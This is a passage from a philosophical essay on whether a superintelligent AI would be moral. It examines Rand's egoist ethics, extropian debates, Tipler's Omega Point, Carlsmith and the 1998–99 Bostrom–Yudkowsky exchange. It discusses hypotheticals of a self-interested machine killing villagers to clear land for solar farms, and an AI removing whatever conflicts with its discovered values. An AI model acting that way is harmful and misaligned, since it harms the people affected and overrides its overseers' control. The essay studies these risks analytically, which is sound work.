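1. A value is "that which one acts to gain and/or keep". So values exist only where something acts towards a goal, and where success or failure makes a difference to it.
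2. Only living things face the alternative of existing or not existing. Matter changes its form but never disappears, whereas an organism has to keep acting or it dies.
3. So only life makes values possible.
4. An organism's own life is the one thing it pursues for its own sake. Its life is therefore its standard of value, and whatever furthers that life is good for it.
5. Other animals know by instinct how to survive. Human beings have to work it out, and they do so by reason.
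6. So a human being should live by reason, for the sake of his own life.

To support the third step, Rand asks readers to imagine an immortal robot that moves and acts but that nothing can damage or change. She says it could have no values because it would have nothing to lose. Moen writes that, for Rand, talking about values without lives is like talking about funerals without deaths.

Values of this kind differ from one being to another, since what is good for the cat is bad for the mouse, but they are not matters of opinion. A mushroom either poisons a person or it does not, whatever he believes about it. Rand thought she had derived values from facts in this way, which would close the is-ought gap. Her followers at the Ayn Rand Institute still advertise Bayer's *How to Build a Secular, Scientific Morality* as showing that she validated a fully scientific ethics.

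### From "valued" to "valuable"

Michael Huemer's *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"* lists eight flaws in the argument, each of which he considers fatal. One is that "value" changes meaning. If a value is anything a person acts to get, then heroin is a value for an addict. The conclusion that life is *valuable* requires "value" to mean something that really is good. In that sense the argument's first step is false, because people often pursue what is bad for them, as Rand herself says.

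Robert Nozick made a related objection in "On the Randian Argument" (1971). Even if nobody can value anything without being alive, it does not follow that life is itself a value. Nobody can recover from an illness without first being ill, but that does not make illness worth having.

Huemer also disputes the biology in the fourth step. Natural selection favours organisms that copy their genes, even when reproducing kills them, as it does salmon that swim upriver to spawn. The last step also assumes what Rand set out to prove. Even if life is the only thing good for its own sake, an altruist could conclude that he should protect everybody's life. To rule this out, Rand has to add that each person should pursue only what is good for himself, which is the self-interested morality she was arguing for.

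A defender can answer the point about heroin with Moen's explanation that Rand had two definitions of value, one descriptive and one normative, and developed the second from the first. On this reading, watching animals pursue things only teaches us what the concept of value is for. Once we have that concept, we can see that a person who wants to live needs food and does not need heroin, whatever he craves. This seems right, but the argument applies only to someone who wants to live, and it gives the altruist no reason to stop caring about other people's lives.

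The argument also shifts from survival to flourishing. Rand's standard is not mere survival but the life of "man qua man", the life proper to a rational being, and she uses it to condemn people who live by stealing. Huemer objects that the argument was about literal survival. In a blog discussion, Cato Unbound's *instrumentalist egoism* (2010), he cites Rand's later remark that life or death is man's only fundamental alternative as evidence that "living" means not dying. If so, a thief who stays alive meets the standard. If "life" means a properly rational life throughout the argument, the earlier steps fail, since bacteria face death without being rational. Huemer adds that Rand never provides an independent test of which lives are proper.

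Rand's defenders can say that living rationally is how human beings survive over seventy or eighty years. A thief needs other people to keep producing things to steal, and he needs to avoid getting caught, so theft is a bad long-term policy even for someone who cares only about himself. This is plausible as a rule of thumb. But as Huemer points out, it shows only that people should usually be rational, and some thieves die old and rich. Rand concludes that people should always be rational, and her argument doesn't seem able to rule out exceptions.

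### The choice to live

The argument also depends on a person's choice to live. In her essay "Causality versus Duty", Rand says that if a man chooses to live, a rational ethics will tell him how to do it. If he does not, "nature will take its course." For Rand, no moral rule requires him to choose life, because moral rules apply only after he has made that choice.

This makes it hard to see how her ethics can bind everyone. Moen quotes the philosopher Darryl Wright on suicide terrorists, who want to destroy themselves along with other people. They have not chosen to live, so it seems they have no obligations. Douglas Rasmussen tries to avoid this problem by saying that life is valuable because of what it is, whether or not anyone chooses it. Moen replies that Rasmussen relies on biological facts about life, which do not settle what anybody ought to do.

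Nathaniel Branden, for many years Rand's closest associate, argued that people who reject life as their standard contradict themselves, because every action presupposes being alive. Moen replies that a hedonist can value his life a great deal, because only the living have pleasures, and still hold without contradiction that pleasure is what ultimately matters. Moen himself proposes that happiness is the ultimate purpose of valuing things, while life is the right standard for practical reasoning. This may improve Rand's ethics for human beings, but it would leave her ethics with little to offer a mind that cannot be happy.

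A mind that does not face death is an even harder case for the theory. If Rand is right about the indestructible robot, it has no values and ethics does not apply to it. Yet she says that the robot moves and acts. Suppose it builds one solar farm after another and removes whatever is in the way, including people. It is then acting to gain something, which is how she defines having a value. A follower of Rand could refuse to call the solar farms its values, but the robot would be just as dangerous.

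Unlike the robot, real machines can break. But a program with copies in a hundred data centres might be in little danger, and even a vulnerable machine need not treat its own survival as its ultimate value. The machine that wants to clear the inhabited valley would melt itself down for parts if that generated more electricity. It could go on for centuries without ever making the choice to live that Rand's ethics requires, whereas a person who does not make that choice soon dies.

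Members of the extropians' mailing list argued about a version of this problem in May 1998. Mark Crosby (1998), in *Objectivism and Extropianism*, quoted the engineer William Powers, who held that any control system has a purpose, even if it is not alive and cannot think. Daniel Ust (1998), posting as Technotranscendence, replied in the same thread that a plant lives longer because it turns its leaves to the light, while the cruise control in his car continues to exist whether or not it keeps the car at a steady speed.

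Ust's distinction is a good one, but it may group some computers with the plant. Huemer remarks that he might destroy his computer if it stopped working properly. An AI system whose owners will delete it if it performs badly also has to succeed to keep existing. It could meet Ust's test without caring whether it survived.

### How far the extropians followed Rand

Several people in that thread, including Crosby and Ust, had different opinions of Rand. Ust defended most of her philosophy but dismissed her hostility to libertarians as silly. Crosby had read none of her books. He wholeheartedly agreed with a summary of her views on rights, but thought her ethics "somewhat simplistic", since staying alive sometimes means destroying other life. Ust saw no problem with this, because for Rand values belong to individuals, and one individual may have to eat another or shoot an attacker. Ust quotes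 another member, Kathryn Aegis, who wrote that many extropians were interested in Objectivist ideas and that both groups ended up at the same lectures. She recommended taking the best from each.

The movement's official statement of its shared values, *The Extropian Principles* (More 1998), also keeps some distance from Rand. The philosopher Max More, who co-founded the movement's magazine in 1988, puts *Atlas Shrugged* among the first ten books he recommends there, but warns that a place on the list does not imply full agreement. The Principles favour reason, self-direction and voluntary exchange, all of which Rand would have liked. But More says twice that they are not absolute truths and once that they are not universal values, whereas Rand claimed a great deal more for her ethics.

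More's politics had also become less Randian. His 1995 version made "spontaneous order" one of the main principles and said that the free market embodied it. The 1998 version replaced this with "open society", which it said could include many kinds of institution, provided people were free to leave them.

In May 2002, list members were arguing about whether the Principles were objectively correct or just expressed what extropians wanted. Lee Corbin proposed five ways of regarding people who reject them. At one extreme, such people are as wrong as someone who thinks that 2 + 2 = 5. At the other, they are as entitled to their values as extropians are to theirs, and no objective standard can compare the two. In *Do we believe in the Extropian Principles?*, a member who called himself Reason (2002) chose the second extreme in principle but admitted moving away from it when people made his life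 difficult.

Harvey Newstrom took the objective side. He thought the Principles described real trends in human history, along with practices, such as open society, that people could show to work better than the alternatives. Reason accepted the evidence but replied that preferring those trends and practices was still subjective. For example, even if Newstrom showed that open societies produce more inventions, someone who valued obedience over inventions would not be making a factual mistake.

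More himself left the question open. In a message that Corbin quoted, he said he had not presented the Principles as universal values because the arguments about objectivity were hard to resolve. He believed that the Principles *worked* for everyone but was not certain that everyone was rationally compelled to accept any basic values. He wrote that even people who thought values subjective would find the Principles made good sense, "so long as those persons ultimately value life." This condition is close to Rand's choice to live, and More, like Rand, does not say that reason requires anyone to make that choice.

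Corbin and Rafal Smigrodzki went further and agreed that no system of ethics would be compelling to all minds in the way mathematics is. They therefore rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent mind must reach the right values by thinking, which the argument from intelligence to goodness assumes. The two threads show that extropians disagreed about whether values are objective at all, though we can't tell how common each opinion was from a few talkative members.

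Outsiders sometimes missed this. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) described More's philosophy as a mix of Rand's individualism and Nietzsche's rejection of conventional morality, and said that extropians had recognised that morals are relative. That description fits Reason much better than Newstrom. Some Objectivists disliked transhumanism because they thought Rand's view of human nature implied a limited lifespan. The Rational Argumentator's *The Objectivist-Extropian Synthesis* says that supporters of each philosophy too often call the two incompatible. It argues that if a person's life is his ultimate value, he should want to abolish ageing. Rand's robot makes this conclusion slightly awkward, because the nearer people came to being indestructible, the less they would have to lose. But a person who never aged could still die in an accident, so Rand's argument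 would still apply to him.

### Peter Voss on intelligence and morality

Peter Voss, whom More thanks in the Principles for commenting on drafts, was interested in Rand and made his career in artificial intelligence. He started in electronics, then built a software company that was trading on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange within seven years. In 1993 he sold his share to study philosophy, psychology and computer science. In 2001 he founded a company to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that can learn and reason about almost any subject. The Intel podcast InTechnology later introduced him as one of three people who helped coin the term.

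Nikola Danaylov (2014) interviewed Voss in *Peter Voss on AI*, under the headline "Having more intelligence will be good for mankind!" Their subjects included Rand, intelligence and morality, and Danaylov's second interview a month later returned to whether and how higher intelligence can make people moral. Voss was clearly interested in both Rand and the link between intelligence and morality, but it does not follow that he based his hopes for AGI on Rand's derivation.

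Voss (2006) had explained those hopes earlier. He said that he had not explored the question in much depth, but had a strong sense that AGIs would make people "more rational and moral" by helping them think through their decisions. In his view, everyone ultimately wants people to be happy and live good lives, but short-term decisions such as starting a war often have the opposite result. He thought a machine that showed people the likely results in advance would help them choose better.

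This is a modern version of Socrates' art of measurement. Better forecasts would probably prevent some wars, since leaders do start wars they expect to be short and easy. But Voss assumes that everyone already wants a good outcome, by which he means happiness for people in general, a much more generous aim than the self-interest Rand recommended.

Voss then discussed how AGIs would treat people, and began by saying that they would understand the consequences of their own actions and of ours. Such understanding is part of instrumental rationality, which the machine in the valley already has. Neither Rand's argument nor better foresight obviously gives it a reason not to kill the people who live there.

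### Who is worth trading with

Rand's ethics would make the motivation premise fairly easy to defend. A machine that had chosen to live would need no special concern for morality, because acting morally would be the way to get what it already wanted. The content premise is harder to defend, because a machine that was moral by Rand's standard would act in its own interests and would treat human beings well only if doing so served those interests.

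Rand was confident that self-interest and decent treatment of others go together. She taught that rational people deal with one another as traders, exchanging value for value, and that their interests do not really conflict. The case for this is good when the parties are roughly equal in strength. Suppose two farmers each produce 100 sacks of grain a year, or 120 if they trade tools and labour. If one attacked the other to take his land, he would get 200 sacks a year if he won and nothing if he lost. With an even chance of winning, he would average 100 sacks by attacking, so he does better by trading. With a 99% chance, he would average 198, so he does better by attacking.

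Economists point out that the strong can gain by trading even with people who are worse at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still benefits from employing him, because this gives her more time for surgery. But this only shows that trading can be better than leaving the other person alone, not that it is better than taking what they have. The villagers might repair solar panels for the machine, and it might find their work useful. But if the land under their houses is worth a thousand times more, a machine that cares only about itself will prefer the land.

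Rand argued that looters, the people who live by force, could not survive without their victims. Her argument does not apply here, because the machine would remove the villagers and then run on sunlight. Fear of retaliation might restrain it if other powerful machines would punish it, but then the villagers' safety would depend on whether those machines had any reason to care about them.

Huemer raises the same problem without referring to machines. Rand says that each person is an end in himself and that nobody may sacrifice one person to another. If this means that Smith's life is an end *for Smith*, it gives Jones no reason not to use Smith. If it means that Smith's life matters in itself, Rand has given up her view that everything valuable is valuable for somebody, and Jones may have to care about Smith for Smith's sake. Huemer also asks whether an egoist who could gain a dime by torturing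 and killing five hundred people ought to do it. A follower of Rand will say that no rational person could gain by this. That is usually true of human beings, but in large part because they have to deal with police, neighbours and a troubled conscience.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which More included in a longer reading list, the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from bargains between self-interested people. He accepted that animals, and people too severely disabled to contribute, fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Goertzel recalls a similar thought from his extropian friend Sasha Chislenko, who once said, only half joking, that air should have a price and that anyone unable to pay should suffocate. Goertzel adds that Chislenko was unfailingly generous in his own life.

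More gives two reasons for benevolence in the 1998 Principles. The first is that kindness tends to bring kindness in return, but that would give a superintelligence little reason to be kind to people who could do nothing for it. The second is that a benevolent disposition is more stable and enjoyable than a hostile one. This reason would apply even to how one treats the weak, but it depends on human psychology, and a mind engineered differently might find hostility just as comfortable.

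Not every extropian expected the strong to look after the weak. In 1993 the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose *Mind Children* is also among More's ten recommended books, told the writer Mark Dery that it didn't matter what people did, because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket." Goertzel found this hard to reconcile with More's prediction that the ideal extropian would overflow with benevolence. More's Principles suggest that human beings could instead avoid becoming the weaker party by merging with their intelligent machines. People who merged might remain worth trading with, but those who could not afford to, or did not want to, would have to rely on something other than the self-interest of those who had.

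## Omega Point cosmologies and the belief that the universe tends towards good

People with nothing to offer a superintelligence could not count on its self-interest, but some writers had another reason for hope. They thought life and mind have been developing for billions of years towards an end that is good for everyone. If so, the most powerful minds will be good because of where the universe is heading. Someone can believe this without deciding whether there are moral facts or whether knowing them would motivate anyone.

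### Teilhard's Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) was a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest who tried to combine Catholicism with evolution. His superiors sent him to China and forbade him to publish his philosophical works, so *The Phenomenon of Man*, which he finished in 1940, was not published until the year he died. The American physicist Frank Tipler took the name "Omega Point" from Teilhard, whose argument he summarises in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994).

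Teilhard thought that, besides the "tangential" energy physicists measure, all matter has a psychic "radial" energy. This energy becomes more concentrated over time, which drives life towards greater complexity and consciousness. Living things spread over the Earth, and thinking beings later covered it with a layer of thought, the "noosphere". Because the Earth is round and finite, people cannot keep moving apart, so they have to communicate and organise themselves more and more closely. Teilhard believed the noosphere would eventually merge into a single supreme mind united with God, which he called the Omega Point.

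Physicists expected the universe to run down until it had no usable energy left, but Teilhard thought that the Omega Point must escape this fate. He argued that progress that ended in death would not "satisfy the ultimate requirements of our action", which is hardly evidence that there will be an Omega Point, even if it is a reason to want one. The biologist Peter Medawar called most of *The Phenomenon of Man* nonsense. Tipler also thinks that Teilhard was completely wrong about radial energy, though he points out that most French biologists of the time rejected Darwinism too. Teilhard himself was not certain of a happy ending, and considered the possibility that evil would grow alongside good until humanity split in two over whether to accept the Omega Point.

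### Infinitely many thoughts in a finite time

Tipler tried to derive a similar ending from physics alone. He counts something as alive if it carries information that natural selection preserves, and he regards a human mind as a program running on a brain. A mind could then move to other hardware when conditions became too hot for molecules. For Tipler, whether life can last for ever depends on whether the universe allows unlimited computation.

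A universe that will collapse seems not to allow it, because it has only a finite time left. Tipler replies that what matters to a mind is how many thoughts it has, not how much time passes on a clock. Suppose one hour remains. A mind spends half an hour on its next thought, a quarter of an hour on the one after that, and seven and a half minutes on the third. In hours, the times add up like this:

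1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

After ten thoughts the mind has about 3.5 seconds left, and after twenty it has about three thousandths of a second. But it can always fit another thought into half the remaining time, so it would have infinitely many thoughts before the hour is up and never experience a last one.

It would also need a great deal of energy. Storing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy proportional to the temperature, and a collapsing universe gets hotter without limit. If each thought stored one bit and the temperature doubled with each thought, every thought would need twice as much energy as the one before, in half the time, so the power supply would have to quadruple.

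Tipler's other conditions are demanding too:

- The universe must have a finite volume and eventually collapse.
- It must collapse faster in some directions than in others. This makes it hotter in some directions, and life can draw power from the difference in temperature.
- Light must be able to travel around the whole universe infinitely many times before the end, so that no part of the mind loses touch with the rest.
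- Memory must grow without limit, because a mind with a fixed memory would eventually start repeating itself.
- There must be suitable particle states at ever higher energies, so that life can store information after atoms have broken apart.

The requirement about light is very unlikely to be met by chance. The universe would have to shrink by a factor of about 70 in one direction while staying roughly the same size in the other two, then do the same in another direction, and so on forever. Tipler thinks life would steer the collapse with small pushes, which have large effects in a chaotic system. To do so, life must have spread through the entire universe by shortly after the collapse begins, about 10¹⁸ years from now. All of space would then become a computer, which Tipler identifies with God.

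### Why the last minds would be kind

In the London Review of Books, the philosopher John Leslie described Tipler's God as uniting an infinite collection of "infinitely complex, loving minds". Tipler's physics, if it worked, would explain why the minds are complex, but he needs further arguments to show that they are loving.

Tipler expects the final computer to resurrect everyone who has ever lived by running exact copies of them, if necessary by simulating every possible person. He admits that the resurrected dead could neither pay for their immortality nor force the computer to grant it, which would leave them powerless.

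Tipler is optimistic partly because, if the computer waits long enough, looking after every human being will take only a tiny share of its resources. He says that since doing good would take only slightly more resources than doing evil, we can probably count on good, "especially if the Person making the choice is basically good." But this only removes a reason not to help. Tormenting the dead would also take few resources, and leaving them dead would take even fewer. By adding that the Person might be basically good, Tipler assumes much of what he needs to show.

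Tipler also appeals to Robert Axelrod's work on repeated games. Suppose two players get 3 points each in every round in which they cooperate. A player who cheats gets 5 points in that round, but the other player never cooperates again, and both get 1 point in every later round. If the chance of another round is always *w*, a player who cooperates can expect 3/(1 − *w*) points and a player who cheats can expect 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is better whenever *w* is more than one half. The minds near the Omega Point expect to deal with one another infinitely many times, so for them *w* is close to 1.

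This gives them a good reason to cooperate with one another, but not with the dead. Cheating a player who cannot retaliate earns 5 points in every round. Tipler answers that the most efficient way to follow a cooperative strategy is to be kind to everyone whenever kindness requires little sacrifice. That is often true for humans, because they cannot easily tell which strangers will matter to them later, but a mind that knew nearly everything could tell.

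Tipler also argues that the last minds will want complete knowledge, including of history, and will recreate people to study them. But a historian who wanted to understand the Black Death would need to recreate the plague as well as its victims. Curiosity might lead such a mind to run people's lives again without giving it any reason to improve them.

Tipler concludes that if we are granted immortality, it will be because the Omega Point loves us. He takes his definition of love from the economist Gary Becker, who said that to love someone is to treat their welfare as an end in itself. Axelrod's results show at most that acting kindly can benefit the person who does it, and someone who is kind only for that benefit does not love anyone in Becker's sense.

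Even if these minds were loving, they would not treat all creatures alike. Tipler thinks they could resurrect cockroaches but would have no reason to give them eternal life. A human being with enough time and memory could solve any solvable problem, whereas a cockroach with extra memory would only repeat itself. Pets would be included if their owners wanted them. This standard suits human beings because they meet it, but Tipler concedes that the beings of the far future, not he, will decide whom to include.

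The theory also gives little indication of how powerful minds will behave before the Omega Point. Tipler dedicates his book to three of his wife's grandparents, whom the Nazis killed, and promises that their hope of resurrection will be fulfilled. Even if he is right, the Omega Point did not prevent their deaths. A superintelligence could similarly kill everyone in the valley, even if they were all resurrected 10¹⁸ years later.

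### How other physicists responded

Birtel wrote in the journal *Zygon* that Tipler's book provoked responses from outrage to incredulity. The cosmologist George Ellis called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience" in a 1994 *Nature* review. He thought Tipler had a fertile imagination but had ignored the normal discipline of science and philosophy.

David Deutsch, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing, was much more sympathetic. *The Fabric of Reality* (Deutsch 1997) argues that Tipler's exaggerated claims had led most scientists to miss a valuable idea. Tipler usually starts from the postulate that life will continue for ever, whereas Deutsch starts from what he calls the Turing principle, which says that it is physically possible to build a computer that can simulate any physically possible environment. Such a computer would need unlimited memory and an unlimited number of steps.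 Deutsch thought that only a universe ending in an Omega Point could provide them, and inferred that we live in one.

A sceptic might object that nobody has seen a computer take infinitely many steps. Deutsch replies that every scientific theory goes beyond observed cases, and that a principle of "approximate" universality would explain nothing. This is a reasonable argument for taking the principle seriously, but it seems a weak basis for a conclusion about the fate of the universe.

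Deutsch rejects Tipler's theology. He argues that the last minds would still have to obey the laws of physics, would make mistakes at every moment before the end, and could not speak to us or work miracles. He also doubts that anyone can predict what they would want. He imagines an ancient master builder who learns what modern builders can do. The builder would confidently predict mile-high cathedrals and be wrong, because people no longer want them. In notes added to an online copy of Deutsch's chapter, Tipler replies that such a building is still too expensive. But Deutsch had said that a mile-high cathedral would take a smaller share of our wealth than a modest one took in the builder's time.

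Deutsch does not entirely follow his own advice, because later in the chapter he writes that the culture of the last minds will "presumably be peaceful and benevolent beyond our wildest dreams". If we cannot tell whether these minds would want to resurrect us, we seem to have little reason to presume that they will be benevolent.

He also wrote that the Omega Point theory deserved to be the accepted account of the future until somebody refuted it. A year later, in 1998, two teams of astronomers studying distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Unless the cause of this acceleration eventually weakens or reverses, the universe will never collapse. Tipler later suggested that future life could cancel the acceleration by annihilating ordinary matter, but the theory then depends on another universe-scale feat of engineering.

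Tipler deserves credit for making predictions that people could check. Three of them were specific enough to compare with later measurements:

| | Tipler's prediction | Later measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the top quark | 165–205 GeV | about 173 GeV |
| Mass of the Higgs boson | 200–240 GeV | about 125 GeV |
| Hubble constant, the present rate of expansion (km/s per megaparsec) | 45 or less | about 67–73 |

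He was right about the top quark, but wrong about the Higgs boson and the Hubble constant. Interviewed by the science journalist John Horgan (2024) in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, he still insists that the theory is hard, falsifiable physics.

### A moral direction in evolution

The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds a milder view that does not need the universe to collapse. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he argues that evolution, in which he includes technology, moves towards greater complexity, knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love. Monotheists say God has these qualities without limit, so Kurzweil thinks evolution moves towards God without ever getting there. He predicts that intelligence will eventually spread through the universe and wake it up.

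The evidence for such a direction is strongest for complexity, but even there biologists disagree about what it shows. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould pointed out that life began about as simple as it could be, so it had little room to change except by becoming more complex. Tipler discusses Gould's data on the brain sizes of carnivores and hoofed mammals, relative to their bodies. The average rose over millions of years, but so did the variation, and some species always had very small brains. Tipler replies that the averages could have fallen again but did not. He counts this as progress, by which he means an increase in the information stored in living things.

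That may be a fair answer about information, but it does not support Kurzweil's claim about love. On Gould's account, carnivores' brains grew because their prey were getting cleverer, and the prey got cleverer because carnivores were eating them. Both became more intelligent without becoming any kinder to each other. It also would not follow that a trend was good just because evolution had produced it, since that inference would try to cross the is-ought gap.

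Besides the trend, Kurzweil has a more practical reason for hope, which depends on how people build and use superintelligent machines. In the same book, he discusses the dangers of these machines at length, but he hopes they will reflect human values because they will develop within human society.

There is little evidence that these ideas made anyone confident that a superintelligence would be good. An article from the transhumanist organisation IEET defends "Soft Tiplerianism", which borrows the general idea of resurrection from Tipler, Teilhard, Kurzweil and others without proposing a method, and accepts that current observations do not support Tipler's cosmology. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Omega Point Theory* also presents the theory mainly as an account of how life could last for ever and raise the dead. Wanting to live again in the distant future is different from expecting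 the first superintelligent machine to be kind.

The cosmic argument does not depend on the knowledge, motivation or strength premises. Tipler expects future minds to be kind because kindness helps them survive, and Kurzweil expects them to be loving because evolution produces love. The argument instead assumes that the trend towards good is real and will hold for whatever minds come next. It also needs a version of the content premise, because the universe could be heading towards something magnificent that has little place for human beings.

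The British crystallographer J. D. Bernal described such a future in *The World, the Flesh, and the Devil* (1929). The book inspired the physicist Freeman Dyson, whose work inspired Tipler. Bernal imagined a new form of intelligent life that would leave the Earth and reorganise the stars. The old humanity might stay behind in "a human zoo", run so cleverly that the people inside would never realise they were there for observation and experiment.

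### Carlsmith on deep atheism

In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the opposite attitude, which he calls "deep atheism". A deep atheist denies that there is a perfectly good God and also refuses to assume that nature is good or that intelligence is good by itself. Carlsmith finds this attitude above all in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, who once expected superintelligence to be good.

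Much of the case against trusting nature comes from old arguments about God. Wasp larvae eat caterpillars alive from the inside, and old elephants starve when their last teeth fall out. Yudkowsky adds the example of biologists who hoped that animals would evolve to limit their own breeding to avoid running out of food. When Michael Wade bred beetles for small populations, Yudkowsky says, the adults ate eggs and larvae. Carlsmith checked Wade's figures and found that these beetles were on average less cannibalistic than the comparison group. Wade does report that some of the small populations were more cannibalistic, so Yudkowsky exaggerates an example that has some basis.

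Carlsmith also reconstructs a more general argument. If a perfect God had made everything, we could expect things to be good before looking at them. Without God, we have no such reason to expect that what exists is what ought to exist. If we shake a box of sand and think that only a sandcastle would be good, we should expect to find something else, which will probably be neither good nor bad. Carlsmith notes that this depends on what we value, since almost any result will do if we only want the sand not to suffer. The argument also applies only to what we should expect before we look, and evidence can quickly change that.

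Yudkowsky takes a similar view of intelligence, which Carlsmith summarizes as "Mind is just Nature, organized and amplified." Yudkowsky has no doubt that a superintelligence could reshape the world, but he thinks intelligence alone cannot determine its goals.

Carlsmith thinks that moral realists who believe that moral facts lie outside the natural world make a mistake like the theist's. If those facts have no influence on nature, we have no reason to think that our moral intuitions match them, and machines would be no better placed to know them than we are. If the facts influence us through reason, we should expect aliens and AI systems to agree with us about morality once everyone is clever enough, just as we expect them to agree about mathematics. Carlsmith says that few realists are willing to rely on this prediction. Some say instead that the machines might know what is right and not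 care, which makes the moral facts much less comforting.

A realist could reply that numbers do not causally affect our brains either, yet we know a lot about them. If moral knowledge works the same way, other intelligent minds may well reach the same moral conclusions.

Carlsmith does not think distrust is always wise. People can have good evidence that a parent, an institution or a natural process is reliable, and constant vigilance is tiring and uses up resources. Even Yudkowsky trusts the values that human beings already have. Nature produced those too, but through the particular way humans evolved, and he sees no reason to expect the same values in a machine that came about differently.

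## Bostrom and Yudkowsky's exchange on superintelligence and morality, 1998-1999

In December 1998 Yudkowsky, then in his teens, still expected a superintelligence to do what was right. He defended this view on the extropians' mailing list against several other members. One was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, whose later thesis about intelligence and final goals Kornai hoped to override. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both thought a superintelligence could probably find out what is right, but they disagreed about whether it would then do it and whether people should choose its values.

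### A mind that starts with every goal at zero

Yudkowsky was designing an AI that would improve its own code until it became superintelligent. It would begin with every goal at zero value and work out for itself what, if anything, was worth pursuing. In a message from early December, Yudkowsky (1998) explained how such a mind could still make choices. He used the same reasoning to decide what to do with his own life.

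Either every goal has zero value or at least one goal has some. If every goal has zero value, no option is better than any other, so this possibility doesn't affect which option the mind should choose. The mind can ignore it and act as though something matters.

Suppose a machine thinks there is a 99% chance that nothing matters, and it can spend the day investigating ethics or doing nothing. Both options are worth 0 if nothing matters, but if something does, say investigating is worth 10 and idleness 0. Investigating then has an expected value of 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, compared with 0 for idleness. A more pessimistic machine would calculate a smaller value but still prefer to investigate. Finding out what matters therefore becomes the machine's provisional goal, which Yudkowsky called an "Interim" goal.

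Yudkowsky concluded that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was, because it could find out what was right and would then do it.

Yudkowsky called his outlook "Externalism" and on 11 January 1999 summarized it in three rules. The first was that morality is as real and as independent of observers as the mass of a particle. The second was that nobody yet knows what it requires, and the third was that it is probably as strange as quantum physics, since human instincts have no influence on it. The name refers to a morality external to people's opinions and is unrelated to motivational externalism. On motivation, Yudkowsky was much closer to the internalists.

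When another member, Hal Finney, asked on 4 December whether such a morality really existed, Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know. He hoped there was a correct set of choices, just as he hoped there was a correct description of the world, and thought only a superintelligence could settle either question. So he treated the realism premise as a working assumption, but he relied on the knowledge premise.

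### Whether people already know some moral truths

Bostrom first attacked the claim that nobody knows what morality requires. On 4 December, in a thread called *Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, Bostrom wrote that probably everybody on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. Bostrom added that they could no doubt write down many other moral truths, some of which might bear on when to create superintelligence. Bostrom felt fairly sure that postponing it by a year would be right if the delay greatly improved everyone's chances of surviving.

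Yudkowsky replied the same day that he did not even know that torture was wrong. He put the probability that it was "not right" at 90% or more, but could imagine that pain stimulates a valuable kind of thought, or that only the torturer's pleasure counts. He added that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. Bostrom had also suggested that it might not matter if human morality was an arbitrary product of evolution, because "good" is a word in a human language. Yudkowsky answered that someone five hundred years ago could have defended a flat Earth in the same way.

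Yudkowsky thought there was no need to plan for human survival. He argued that superintelligences would be "bound by the same reasoning" if people's survival really was morally important, and would be right not to be bound by it if the reasoning was mistaken. He admitted that if they were not bound by morality at all, "we have a REAL problem". He saw no way to find out except by trying.

The word "bound" covers both the motivation premise and the strength premise, since a slight inclination to spare people would not bind a mind with stronger motives to kill them.

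### Recognising the good and being moved by it

In a reply that Yudkowsky quoted in a message of 6 December, Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and said he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some level of intelligence. He was willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but he treated whether it would be motivated to act on this as a separate question, which Yudkowsky had not done. The weight such a mind gave to morality, he said, would depend on how altruistic it was.

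Bostrom therefore tentatively accepted the knowledge premise and doubted the next two. His example of wicked people supports only the doubt about strength, since a clever murderer may feel some reluctance and kill anyway. A strong internalist could also accept that altruistic minds give morality more weight than selfish ones do. But if recognising the good and being motivated by it are separate questions, as Bostrom said, the motivation could be missing altogether, which is what motivational externalists think.

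Yudkowsky's design suggests a reply to the worry that moral motives may be too weak. People do wrong because evolution gave them other motives, such as greed and fear. A mind that started with every goal at zero would have no such motives, so even a faint moral motive would face little competition. This resembles Anselm's angel, which has only a will for uprightness and cannot want anything else. But the reply works only if discovering a moral truth gives a motive to a mind that had none, and Bostrom was questioning this motivation premise.

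Bostrom concluded that people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences, and preferably connect them to a moral system that places great value on human survival.

### Why Yudkowsky refused to build in values

Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He worried mainly that people would choose the wrong values or define the right ones badly. He said that an AI ordered to preserve human life, but given too rigid a definition of "human", might keep people alive for billions of years without letting them change in any way, even to relieve their boredom, and that he would prefer a quick death.

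He also expected built-in values to conflict with whatever the AI discovered about morality on its own. He thought the AI might then try to remove the source of the conflict, which could endanger people nearby.

Yudkowsky's third reason was that he thought errors in a mind that keeps rewriting itself would either cancel out or amplify. An AI looking for the truth about morality could correct a mistake in its starting assumptions, but an AI that had to protect particular conclusions would carry the mistake into each new version of itself, along with any beliefs that followed from it. He therefore thought programmers should make the AI "seek out *correct* answers, not a particular set of answers".

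The worry about badly defined values was a good one, but it also applies to Yudkowsky's own plan. An AI cannot look for correct answers without some standard of correctness, and its programmers have to supply that standard or whatever produces it. If they get it wrong, the AI may amplify that error too. Programmers can check a machine's arithmetic, but by Yudkowsky's account, nobody knew enough about morality to check a machine's moral answers.

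He acknowledged some doubt, writing that he hoped and prayed the AI would converge on the correct answers, since otherwise he had no idea where it would end up. He also allowed a 1% chance that built-in constraints could lead to paradise in a case where the alternative was extermination.

### Bostrom's proposal of 7 December

Bostrom replied the next day by proposing that people define a moral system that greatly valued their own survival and their gradual transformation into something more than human, and then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. The definition would not need to cover every case, because a superintelligence could work out what people meant by their moral words and how they intended to apply them.

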